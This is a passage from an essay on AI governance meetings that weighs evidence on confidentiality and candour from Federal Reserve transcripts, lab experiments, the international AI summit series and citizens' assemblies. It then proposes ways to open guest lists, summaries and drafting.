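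That conclusion is less reassuring for anyone who wants a meeting to bring out doubts, because the measure tracks topics rather than opinions. It would count a newcomer as influential for raising the right subject, even if the newcomer then agreed with Greenspan about it, and it would miss any objection that nobody voiced.

### Talk that moves elsewhere

Publication can also move frank discussion out of the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that FOMC members negotiate embarrassing disagreements elsewhere so that they do not appear as conflicting votes. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993. The regional presidents, who work in other cities, cast 72 from 1994 to 2013.

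The timing suggests a link to the transcripts, but they are not an obvious cause, because votes had been public all along. Private conversations with governors also cannot explain what happened to newcomers. One former governor recalled Greenspan visiting each of his fellow governors before meetings, but Hansen and colleagues found that their main results became stronger when they left the governors out of the analysis.

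People who know the committee well give mixed accounts. Donald Kohn, who was on the staff in 1993 and later became the Fed's vice chair, told Reuters in *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) that releasing the transcripts had impeded discussion "to some extent", but that members came better prepared. He also thought that recent chairs had reduced spontaneity by sounding out colleagues in advance, which has nothing to do with transcripts. Meade is now cautious about her finding. She told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that members had interrupted one another far less after the change, but she was not sure that this meant they had stopped debating.

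Even a candid discussion may have little effect on the outcome. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy has passed almost one-for-one into the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. An organiser who writes the first draft at an AI meeting might have a similar advantage.

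### A committee in the laboratory

Real committees differ in too many ways for anyone to fully isolate the effect of openness, so Fehrler and Hughes (2018) set up small committees in a laboratory for *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. Each member received private information about which decision was right, and some members' information was better than others'. Members talked, then voted, and had an incentive to appear competent to observers.

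The experiment had three levels of openness: observers saw only the group's decision, the decision and the individual votes, or the discussion as well. A member with poor information helps the group most by admitting it, but in front of observers that admission looks like incompetence. As the theory predicted, openness made the groups worse at pooling what they knew, both when they talked and when they voted.

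An early version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* was subtitled "And Why That May Be A Good Thing". Openness made groups less likely to err when the right choice was to leave things as they were. So if a mistaken change would be very harmful, the people a committee serves may prefer an open committee to a secret one, even though the open one pools information badly. Individuals also changed their behaviour less than the theory predicted.

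This result complicates the usual defence of closed AI meetings. It favours openness for a panel deciding whether a company should release a powerful new model, because the status quo is not to release it and a mistaken release might be disastrous. But when a meeting is deciding whether to call for a halt to AI development, the status quo is to carry on, and openness might make the guests too reluctant to recommend a needed change. The experiment cannot show whether it is worse to make a mistaken change or to miss a needed one.

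### Arguing, bargaining and playing to the gallery

Economists mostly ask whether people reveal what they know, while political theorists have worried more about whose interests people argue for. The theorists expect secrecy to have both good and bad effects.

Jon Elster's *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998) compared the convention that wrote the American constitution in secret in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789, which met in front of a public gallery. He argued that speakers with an audience have to present their demands as good for everybody, and that even hypocrites are partly bound by what they have said. But an audience also rewards showy speeches and makes it embarrassing to back down. Behind closed doors, people bargain more openly over their own interests and change their minds more easily. Meade and Stasavage note that James Madison, who was at the American convention,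 thought secrecy had been critical to its success.

Simone Chambers distinguished two effects of secrecy in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004). Secrecy can improve speakers' reasoning by freeing them from the temptation to pander to a crowd, but it can also narrow their reasoning because they don't have to justify themselves to people who are absent. Two AI companies discussing a safety test in private might admit that their current tests are poor, then agree on a replacement that suits them both but protects their customers badly.

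Business lobbyists are a good test because one would expect the narrowing to be worst among them. In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin compared the arguments lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm made to officials in private with those they made in public. He found little sign that openness made their arguments more public-spirited. The lobbyists were already appealing to the public interest in private, presumably because nothing else would have persuaded officials.

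Naurin's result suggests that admitting reporters would not necessarily make an AI executive sound less selfish to a senator. But the lobbyists he studied were talking to officials, who are supposed to serve the public, so his result is a poor guide to what executives say to one another when nobody in the room has that duty.

Andrea Prat, one of the three economists who later studied the Fed, gives another reason why openness can help in one place and harm in another. His paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between showing outsiders what an expert does and showing them the results. If outsiders see the results, they can reward experts who are right. If they see only the action, an expert is tempted to do what a competent person would be expected to do, even when her own information favours a different choice.

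A central banker who misjudges inflation will usually find out within a few years. Nobody can score a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 in time to affect the forecaster's career, so colleagues and journalists judge her by the forecast itself. On Prat's reasoning, publishing her remarks would put her under strong pressure to conform. Some experts might do the opposite. Hansen and colleagues cite models in which experts who know their own information is poor take unexpected positions to look clever. Several guests at Asilomar were already famous for their opinions, and an audience may well have made those opinions harder to soften.

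### How far the findings apply to AI meetings

Some AI meetings are more closed than the Fed's committee, the FOMC, ever was. Before 1993 the public already knew who sat on the committee, what it had decided and how each member had voted. Only the record of who said what was private. The studies therefore give some support to a rule against quoting people, but none to a secret guest list or a text that a few people draft in private, because the FOMC had neither.

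The committee also had a legal duty to set an interest rate, so members who kept an objection to themselves risked having their names on a bad decision. Guests at an AI conference usually have no decision to make, and those who disagree with a statement can leave it unsigned without anyone learning why. They therefore have less reason to speak up, even in complete privacy.

FOMC members also met eight times a year, often for many years, so they could raise an idea at one meeting and return to it at the next. A three-day conference gives people much less time to learn whom they can trust. The Fed evidence probably applies better to a recurring series such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, although its participants change and are not legally required to return.

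The most important difference may be who was listening. Greenspan heard every objection before and after 1993. Publication only added an audience outside the room, and that was enough to make newcomers quieter. The result is little help in predicting whether privacy would make an AI researcher more candid when the person she fears most is her own chief executive, sitting in the same room.

FOMC members, however, spoke more stiffly even though the public could not read their words for five years, by which time many of them would have left. The prospect of being quoted in the press the next morning ought to have at least as strong an effect. It is hard to say how much stronger, because the Fed never tried immediate publication.

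People also prepare more when their words will be published, but this benefit is easier to overlook because defenders of closed meetings seldom count the lost preparation as a drawback. At the Senate's private forum on extreme risks, each guest had thirty seconds to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A guest who expected the estimate to appear in a transcript might have given a safer number, as those defenders would expect, but might also have prepared a defence of it.

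## What changed when AI summits grew larger

Organisers can open a closed meeting by publishing what people say or by letting more people in. The governments' AI summits are a rough test of what letting more people in achieves. About 150 people went to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A little over two years later, India admitted several hundred thousand to the fourth summit, in New Delhi. By then catastrophic risk had gone from being the main subject to one of many.

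The test is rough because there have been only four summits, and much besides their size changed between them.

| Summit | People | Signatories of the widest text | Agenda | On severe risks | Took part but did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 | 28 countries and the EU | Safety of frontier AI | Warning of "catastrophic" harm; plans to test models | None |
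| Seoul, May 2024 | Fewer than at Bletchley Park | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Sixteen companies promised risk thresholds; governments promised shared ones | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 | 61 | Five themes, one of which included safety | No thresholds | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 300,000 to 600,000 | 88 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Seven themes, mostly about spreading AI's benefits | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | No leading AI power |

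The signatory counts for Paris and New Delhi come from Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. New Delhi's attendance is uncertain. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000, while Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) gives 600,000 "recorded participants". The higher figure may count people who came on several days more than once.

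### Seoul: a smaller summit with firmer promises

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit as a "mini summit", partly by video. The UK Government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 50 entries, compared with 120 for Bletchley Park. Academic and civil society bodies made up nine of the 50, or 18%, down from 38%. Companies and their associations made up 36%, slightly more than before. Only two of the nine academic and civil society bodies came from the Global South, both from China, and the list again included no trade union.

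Five of the 20 governments on the list were from the Global South: China, India, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye. But eight of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement are missing from the list, including Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. The list may be incomplete. If those governments were absent, they signed a text that others had drafted, which is what Okolo and Raji warn against.

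At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders met by video on the first day, with a few people from industry. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts reused the Bletchley Park invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text. China was not invited to the session where leaders agreed that text, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes it as having refrained from signing. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the resulting statement, presumably by choice.

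The promises on severe risks were the firmest of the series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. The UK Government announced that the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In the ministers' statement, summarised in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments promised to work on shared thresholds of their own. They singled out models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready for discussion in Paris.

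The smallest summit produced the most specific commitments, but they were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". That would not reassure critics who think companies write their own rules. Civil society groups were also uneasy about the guest list. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reported questions about "who exactly is being included" and which risks took priority.

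### Paris: more countries and a broader agenda

France hosted the third summit with India as co-chair, and over a hundred countries took part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five workstreams: AI public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". The organisers also ran open working groups before the summit, so outsiders could contribute earlier than they could at Bletchley Park.

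The Paris declaration did not include the shared thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, spoke scornfully at the summit of "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

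A broad agenda could still have included strong measures. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had called for a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Such a body would have gone well beyond anything agreed in Seoul, but the summit did not create it.

Civil society groups were disappointed too. The AI Now Institute considered the Paris summit's official theme of public-interest AI promising, and many groups also wanted the summit to tackle the market power of the technology giants. The institute says the lasting news coverage was of President Macron "chest-thumping" about French companies. It also complains that hosts have consistently reserved the second day of these summits for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society representatives present. Chesterman writes that many attendees described the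 Paris summit as a trade show for AI.

### New Delhi: an open venue

India went much further than France. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, noted with approval that it was the first host in the series not to make its summit invitation-only. AI Spectrum India reported that, before the summit, officials consulted more than 500 organisations about the working groups' themes and received over 600 responses from citizens. That is only about one citizen response for every 2.4 million people. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India chaired all seven groups, each with foreign co-chairs.

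Alanoca and Okolo report that Nelson, despite her approval, complained that organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. She said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, so some potential speakers could not come.

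Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes much the same arrangement, with a vast conference and expo, closed-door events for leaders, and a main day for executives and state representatives. Governments negotiate a summit declaration, largely through the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, so a visitor could attend the summit without having any part in negotiating it. Adding another hundred thousand visitors does not add anyone to those talks, and civil society's share of the visitors would be a poor measure of its influence.

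The United States, China, the EU and every G7 country signed the declaration, which refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the other governments that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. This position was consistent with signing, because the declaration committed its signatories to very little.

### Did growth crowd out safety?

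People who want the summits to concentrate on severe risks attribute this history to a larger membership and a wider agenda. Chatham House argues that membership has "bloated" and that safety, which once defined the agenda, now has to compete with promises to develop and spread ever more powerful AI. It expects progress to come from smaller meetings of experts or of countries in one region. CSIS was milder after the Seoul summit, finding "some merit" in the criticism that extra topics had diluted what made the first summit unique.

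Another view is that the first agenda was the narrow one. Brookings attributes the shift to the many countries that want a share in AI and worry that costs, regulation or systems unsuited to local conditions will shut them out. A government whose citizens speak languages that chatbots handle badly may reasonably put that problem ahead of loss of control. Alanoca and Okolo also welcome a "less Western-centric agenda", but are much less happy with how it turned out.

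Their unhappiness is a problem for both explanations. If newcomers had pushed safety aside to make room for their own concerns, then labour, discrimination and the concentration of power should have gained ground. Alanoca and Okolo think that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central and had been pushed aside completely by 2026, while innovation and the promotion of national champions gained ground. AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who have competed for attention for years, have both built up fringe events, such as AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. At New Delhi, both groups were mostly outside the main programme.

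Safety remained on the agenda in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report. The summit's declaration describes secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational" to public trust. But this fell well short of the promise companies made in Seoul not to build a model they could not make safe.

### Hosts, presidents and money

The larger attendance probably did not cause much of this, because the hosts widened the agenda before attendance grew. The agenda first widened at Seoul because South Korea's president wanted to add innovation and inclusivity, and attendance there fell. By that May, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their own summit, nine months away.

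Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities. They add that the early hosts knew a lot about AI safety and that later hosts might not. India had a technology industry to promote, and automation threatened the outsourcing business that many of its workers depend on.

The American government also changed, from President Biden's administration at the first two summits to President Trump's, which was three weeks old when the Paris summit opened. The Trump administration refused to sign the joint statement in Paris but signed the one in New Delhi, at a far bigger summit, so the size of the Paris summit cannot explain the refusal.

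The effect of commercial stakes is harder to separate from the other changes, because those stakes grew steadily throughout. In New Delhi, American officials promoted a programme to export their country's chips, cloud services and models. By 2026, commercial interests might have dominated even a summit of 150 people.

Comparing the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because Britain helped to host both, the invitation list was the same, and they were only six months apart. Seoul was smaller and obtained more from the companies. But it could also build on Bletchley, and companies had already faced six months of questions about their safety work, so the difference cannot be attributed to size.

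### A large closed summit in Dublin

A meeting can be large without being open. Ireland's International AI Summit, planned for 14 October 2026 in Dublin, was a general AI summit rather than a safety meeting, and was not part of the series that began at Bletchley Park. The organisers expected about 1,500 people, ten times as many as at Bletchley Park. According to *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026), the summit was still invitation-only, and its guest list had not been published a few days beforehand.

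Executives of companies or business groups filled 37 of the 45 speaking slots on the agenda, or 82%. Three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister and three of his ministers had seven. The remaining slot went to a trade unionist, whom the organisers added after unions complained in July about the lack of workers on the agenda. The unionist would share ten minutes on the future of work with an employers' group. A panel on health had speakers from three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, but nobody representing patients or health authorities.

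These figures describe the speakers, and the guests may have been more varied. But the companies had more to gain than publicity. Ireland was then chairing the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, including its data protection law. Critics call the package deregulation. A company that could spend the day with the officials negotiating it did not need to influence a summit declaration.

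The Communications Workers' Union, whose representative had the shared slot, also helped to organise a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit with groups including Oxfam and the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. Its organiser, John Bohan, told Carolan that it would be "far more representative" of how workers and communities experience AI, and it probably was. But like the forum that British unions held before Bletchley Park, it let people speak without the ministers and executives they most wanted to reach being there.

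### Splitting the series in two

Velasco and colleagues propose to resolve the conflict between size and focus by giving different subjects different members. They wrote the proposal before the Paris summit and released it again in January 2026, so it anticipated the complaints about New Delhi. The summit would have two tracks:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance of the most advanced AI | AI in the public interest |
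| Members | Governments that meet criteria such as AI capability or expertise, plus leading AI companies, perhaps as observers | A wider group of countries, invited by the host or proposed by a Track 1 committee |
| Who sets the agenda | Track 1 governments | The host |
| Results | Political declarations | Other kinds of result |
| Choice of future hosts | Members bid and vote | No vote |

The summits already had something like two tiers. At Bletchley Park and Seoul, China was in the larger group of governments, while the smaller leaders' meeting consisted mostly of American allies. Track 1 would instead choose its members by capability, which would put China in the inner group. That seems clearly better for preventing a catastrophe, because an agreement on dangerous models is worth much less without one of the two countries that lead in building them.

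Velasco and colleagues agree with safety researchers that a crowded summit tends to reach weaker agreements, and that severe risks need a meeting of their own. They also agree with critics that a select group loses legitimacy and can look like "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". But their proposal does less to meet the critics' concerns. Of the sixteen possible members they suggest for Track 1, only China and India are in the Global South. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, are not on the list and would have less of a role in agreements about severe risks than they had then. The leading laboratories would have a place in Track 1, but the proposal does not reserve one for civil society.

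Velasco and colleagues defend the division partly by arguing that countries with fewer resources already take part in other institutions that deal with AI more broadly. That is a fair point about AI in education or farming, but it does not help a government that worries about losing control of advanced AI and wants a say in how others prevent it. Sumaya Nur Adan, one of the proposal's thirty authors, had argued with two colleagues in 2023 that countries in the Global South could make a real difference to catastrophic risk. According to the proposal, its authors do not all agree with every recommendation.

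Chatham House favours a looser arrangement, in which small groups work out solutions and larger gatherings then adopt them, but it warns that the small groups could reproduce existing inequalities of power. Another problem is that most countries would again see the text only after others had finished it.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it in 2028, Swissinfo reports. The Geneva summit's two priorities are using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). These priorities resemble the subjects of the two proposed tracks, but the published plans do not assign separate members to each.

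Preparations for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva have mixed closed and open formats. In April 2026 about forty people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed the summit's aims at a workshop in Zurich (Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*). The workshop was invitation-only, but anyone could answer an open call for written submissions, and the organisers used both the discussion and the submissions in their report to the Swiss government (Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*). Further consultations are due before the summit.

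The Swiss government has also promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Alanoca and Okolo also want civil society to help design the agenda, and they want the host to support participants who could not otherwise afford Geneva or get a visa. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026), so distance need not keep people away.

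## Ways to keep candour while letting the public check the result

A meeting can promise not to quote people without keeping its guest list secret or having only a few people write its text. Defenders of closed meetings assume that any more open format would make people less candid. But each of the four kinds of closure needs its own remedy, and some remedies reduce candour much less than others.

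### Choosing the guests

The organiser of a small meeting can give up control of some places without making the meeting larger. For example, a trade union federation and an association of African computer scientists could each choose two delegates. The organiser could offer other places by open application, and pay for travel early enough for people to get visas.

OpenAI has used open applications to award money rather than seats. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore recalls advising its 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. An open call at least shows how many people wanted a place. But OpenAI still picked the winners, so reserved seats better answer the complaint that organisers invite people who already agree with them.

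This remedy reduces candour somewhat. Executives may say less in front of a stranger who has to report back to a union's members. But the confidentiality rule would bind the delegate too, and sending the same person to several meetings would help build trust.

### Names and interests

In 2025 nearly forty executives and other experts discussed AI at a forum of the Marconi Society (2026). They met under the Chatham House Rule, except that the organisers could identify the participants. This let outsiders see who had taken part without making any participant answer for a particular remark.

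A published attendee list might keep away a few people, such as an employee whose company doesn't know she is coming. The organiser could omit those names and state how many it omitted. Publishing the other names would do little harm.

A guest list that gives only names does little to answer the charge of capture. It would be more useful if it also showed who paid for the meeting, who funds each guest's work and what financial stake each guest has in AI. The hosts of the Senate's forum on extreme risks could have let outsiders check Stuart Russell's claim about who answered zero by publishing the estimates in two groups, one for guests with a financial interest and one for the rest. But with only seventeen guests, some readers might have guessed who gave which number.

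### Reporting the discussion

On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, delegates met at eight round tables, and the British government published a summary of each that day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names the chairs but attributes no point to any other participant. Three of the chairs were ministers, from Canada, Singapore and Britain, and none worked for an AI company.

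The summaries are surprisingly frank. Participants at the table on loss of control thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could yet rule it out for future ones. They also thought that restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. The declaration that governments issued that day contains nothing so strong. Participants at the table on companies' safety policies noted "a continuing debate" about how far developers should scale up their models' capabilities, and wanted better policies within months.

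A host can publish doubts and disagreements without exposing anyone. This partly answers the objection that experts settle public questions in private, since outsiders can see which options came up, but not how much support each one had. The idea of a pause, for example, may have come from half the participants or from one insistent professor. A chair could add rough numbers, or mention that most of the company representatives were opposed, without doing much harm to candour. Chairs can also leave out whatever embarrasses them, so a second note-taker not chosen by the host would help.

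Withholding a speaker's name offers less protection when only a few people could have made the remark. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), a brief on three days of private discussions, opens its account with an unnamed speaker who wanted the public to know "how crazy fast this feels". The next sentence describes a panel of national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so readers may well guess that one of them said it.

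Publishing written statements barely reduces candour, but the statements reveal little because participants choose what to disclose in them. *Statement of Neil Potts* (Potts, 2023), written for the Senate's forum on elections, described Meta's "comprehensive approach" to protecting elections on its services. Anyone can compare such a statement with the laws a company later supports or opposes, but it doesn't show what the company would concede in conversation.

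Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs went much further when it met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2024. It gave the speakers 14 days to edit the transcript, then published it with their names as *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Meta's representative asked whether Taiwan would test models against its own standards or international ones, and argued that content made with AI is not necessarily harmful. But he and his counterpart at Google spent much of their time describing what their companies were already doing.

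That resembles the stiffness at the Federal Reserve after 1993, although there is no private version of the Taiwanese meeting to compare it with. Delaying a transcript does not fully solve the problem, since the Fed's discussions became stiff despite a five-year delay. For a meeting of experts who are supposed to admit doubts, a chair's summary seems better than a transcript. When a regulator meets the companies it regulates, the public's interest in knowing what the companies asked for probably outweighs the loss of candour.

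### Writing the result

Opening up the drafting reduces candour the least, because a draft need not reveal who suggested what. An organiser can release the first draft for comment, print short dissents from anyone who wants to sign one, and publish the votes on each item, as the Fed did even when its debates were private.

Public comment is of little use unless somebody has to answer it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) offers a partial model. It describes how the company used a survey to revise the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into those it adopted, deferred or set aside, and released the survey data for others to examine.

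Organisers lose nothing by choosing a modest title. "Principles supported by 90% of participants" would be a much smaller claim than "the AI community's shared vision", and readers would be less likely to mistake a narrow circle's agreement for the whole field's.

### Asking people whom nobody invited

A citizens' assembly replaces the invitation list with something close to a lottery. In March 2024 Taiwan held one on how large online platforms should use AI against false information. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* sets out the procedure:

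1. Seven experts advised on the reading material and suggested speakers.
2. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 valid replies.
3. The organisers selected participants from these replies to match the population by sex, age and place of residence. They recruited some digital professionals separately.
4. On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 small groups. Software shared out the speaking time and encouraged the quieter members.

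Fewer than 1% of the messages produced a valid reply, and matching people by age and sex can't correct for whatever made them reply. Those who did were probably more interested in AI than their neighbours, but the ministry had not picked them for their opinions.

Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, believes that the assembly changed the law. Tang says that over 85% of the participants were happy with the final proposals, that these became law within two months, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025. The ministry is more cautious, saying that the results "correspond" to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed, which would require disclosure when advertisers use deepfakes.

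The dates also don't quite fit Tang's version. The cabinet sent the bills to the legislature in May, and the legislature took another two months to pass them (Taipei Times, 2024). Widespread anger about fraud was already a good reason to act. The assembly may have influenced the rule on deepfakes, but it is hard to show that the law would have been different without it. The fall in scams is probably due more to the heavy fines for platforms that leave fake celebrity endorsements online, described in Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

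Companies have sponsored several exercises of their own. Landemore describes Anthropic's. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, cover the others. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports on a university-run assembly in Switzerland.

| Exercise | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | They proposed principles for a model | A test model, less biased in some areas |
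| Meta, 2023 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Discussion with one another and with experts | A more neutral default for AI agents, according to Meta |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 citizens | Random text messages, then matching | Proposals that resemble parts of a later law |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | They ranked sample answers on their own | Some changes to the Model Spec |
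| Six companies and Stanford, 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | Representative samples, online discussion | No product change announced |
| French-speaking Switzerland | 40 residents | Random selection, starting from 7,000 addresses | 20 proposals to policy-makers |

Discussion seems to change people's minds. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports shifts of up to 20.5% on some questions. For the 2025 forum, outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology also checked the briefing material for balance, which made it harder for the six sponsors to steer the participants. But neither Stanford's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names a decision that the forum changed.

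OpenAI's exercise had a clearer effect, within narrow limits. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political and sexual content and over criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the differences into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. The company admits that it never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also chose the prompts, which gave participants no way to say that OpenAI should build its next model more slowly.

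### When consultation replaces power

Many critics who want more participation distrust exercises like these. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that participants in OpenAI's 2023 programme had a "purely advisory" role, and compares the company's efforts to market research. OpenAI had been open about the advisory role. Its announcement, quoted in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, said the experiments were not, for the time being, "intended to be binding". Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls it "participation-washing" when an institution collects criticism and carries on as before.

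Anthropic's record partly supports the charge. Its researchers showed in 2023 that public input could improve a model. But according to Landemore, in January 2026 a small internal team wrote the new constitution for its Claude models with help from a handful of outside experts and the model itself.

People who run such exercises share some of these doubts. Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's forums, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that institutions treated many early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them away from their main decisions. In Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, researchers behind Stanford's online platform write that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". They have good reason to speak well of the method, which makes their admission more credible.

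After a closed meeting, an organiser might publish a draft, collect a thousand comments and change nothing. Promising in advance to answer each major proposal in writing would help. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, go further and argue that the public should be able to contest a company's decisions. Zhang, in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, recommends public money for assemblies, so that they don't depend on the companies they discuss.

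*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that assemblies set out values beforehand and later judge whether institutions followed them. Experts would still handle technical work, confidential information and emergencies. This division seems sensible, provided that institutions face consequences when an assembly finds against them.

### Austin's three criteria

In October 2026 Austin proposed that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The criteria are general. Applied to SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, they would plausibly require the companies to:

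- give people outside the industry, including workers and users, seats with votes on its board (representative);
- publish its funding, draft standards, votes and test results, except for details that would help attackers (transparent);
- accept an outside authority that could overrule it and punish a company for breaking its standards (accountable).

The companies could do the first two tomorrow. They can't create a public supervisor by themselves, although they could lobby for one.

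In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) give a practical reason for wanting independence. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but stops cooperating after losing faith in the others. Each laboratory would prefer a shared slowdown to racing alone, but only if it believes its rivals are slowing down too. If a laboratory engages its own evaluators and sets the thresholds they apply, its rivals can't have that confidence. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments. It would do better on representation than on accountability, because voters could not remove its members. It would also still need technical evaluators with access to the models.

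### Talks that move elsewhere

Organisers object that people who expect disclosure will have the real conversation elsewhere, as Fed governors may have done after 1993. Three executives at an AI conference could do the same over dinner, and the other attendees would then know less than if the meeting had stayed confidential.

The objection is strongest against transcripts. Publishing a guest list or a vote count gives people little reason to take their discussions elsewhere, because neither reveals what anybody said. Publishing successive drafts can even reveal some effects of a private deal. If a principle on transparency became narrower overnight, outsiders would see the change, though not who had arranged it.

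The four companies attended the Taiwanese meeting knowing that the ministry would publish a transcript. But Meta and Google had a strong reason to come, because the ministry had that week become the regulator of large online advertising platforms, as Tang told them at the meeting. A think tank has no such power over its guests, so it should probably rely on remedies that leave their remarks private.

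### Asilomar again

FLI could have opened its 2017 conference in all four respects without attributing a single remark.

| Kind of closure | What FLI did | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Invited every guest | Sixteen of about 150 places for delegates chosen by outside bodies, with travel paid |
| Guest list | Published names and biographies | Financial interests, grants from the sponsors, and the number of people who declined |
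| Attribution | Posted talks with the speakers' approval, but nothing from the breakout groups | A one-page unattributed summary from each group |
| Drafting | Surveyed the guests before and during the meeting, then opened a public forum | A public draft before the meeting, the losing versions, and the votes on each principle |

If 150 people voted, FLI's threshold required 135 supporters for each principle, so sixteen outside delegates could have blocked any principle by voting together. FLI would have had to persuade some of them to pass anything they all opposed. It might reasonably have thought this too much power for a tenth of the room, since the delegates could also have blocked every principle on superintelligence. Eight places would have let them speak in the breakout groups without giving them a veto.

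Publishing the draft would have been easier. FLI was already asking the guests to suggest improvements before they arrived, and it could have asked the public too. Bill Hibbard, whom it had not invited, could then have asked for broader transparency before the wording was final. FLI might still have rejected his proposal, but a published vote would have shown the margin.

Members of a small group might have recognised a colleague's phrasing in the losing versions. To make that less likely, FLI could have published them in one list, without saying which group each came from.

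Signed dissents would have attributed remarks only to guests who consented. Some were willing to be named. Dan Weld and Patrick Lin explained their reservations to FLI by name after the conference, and FLI could have printed those reservations beneath the relevant principles.
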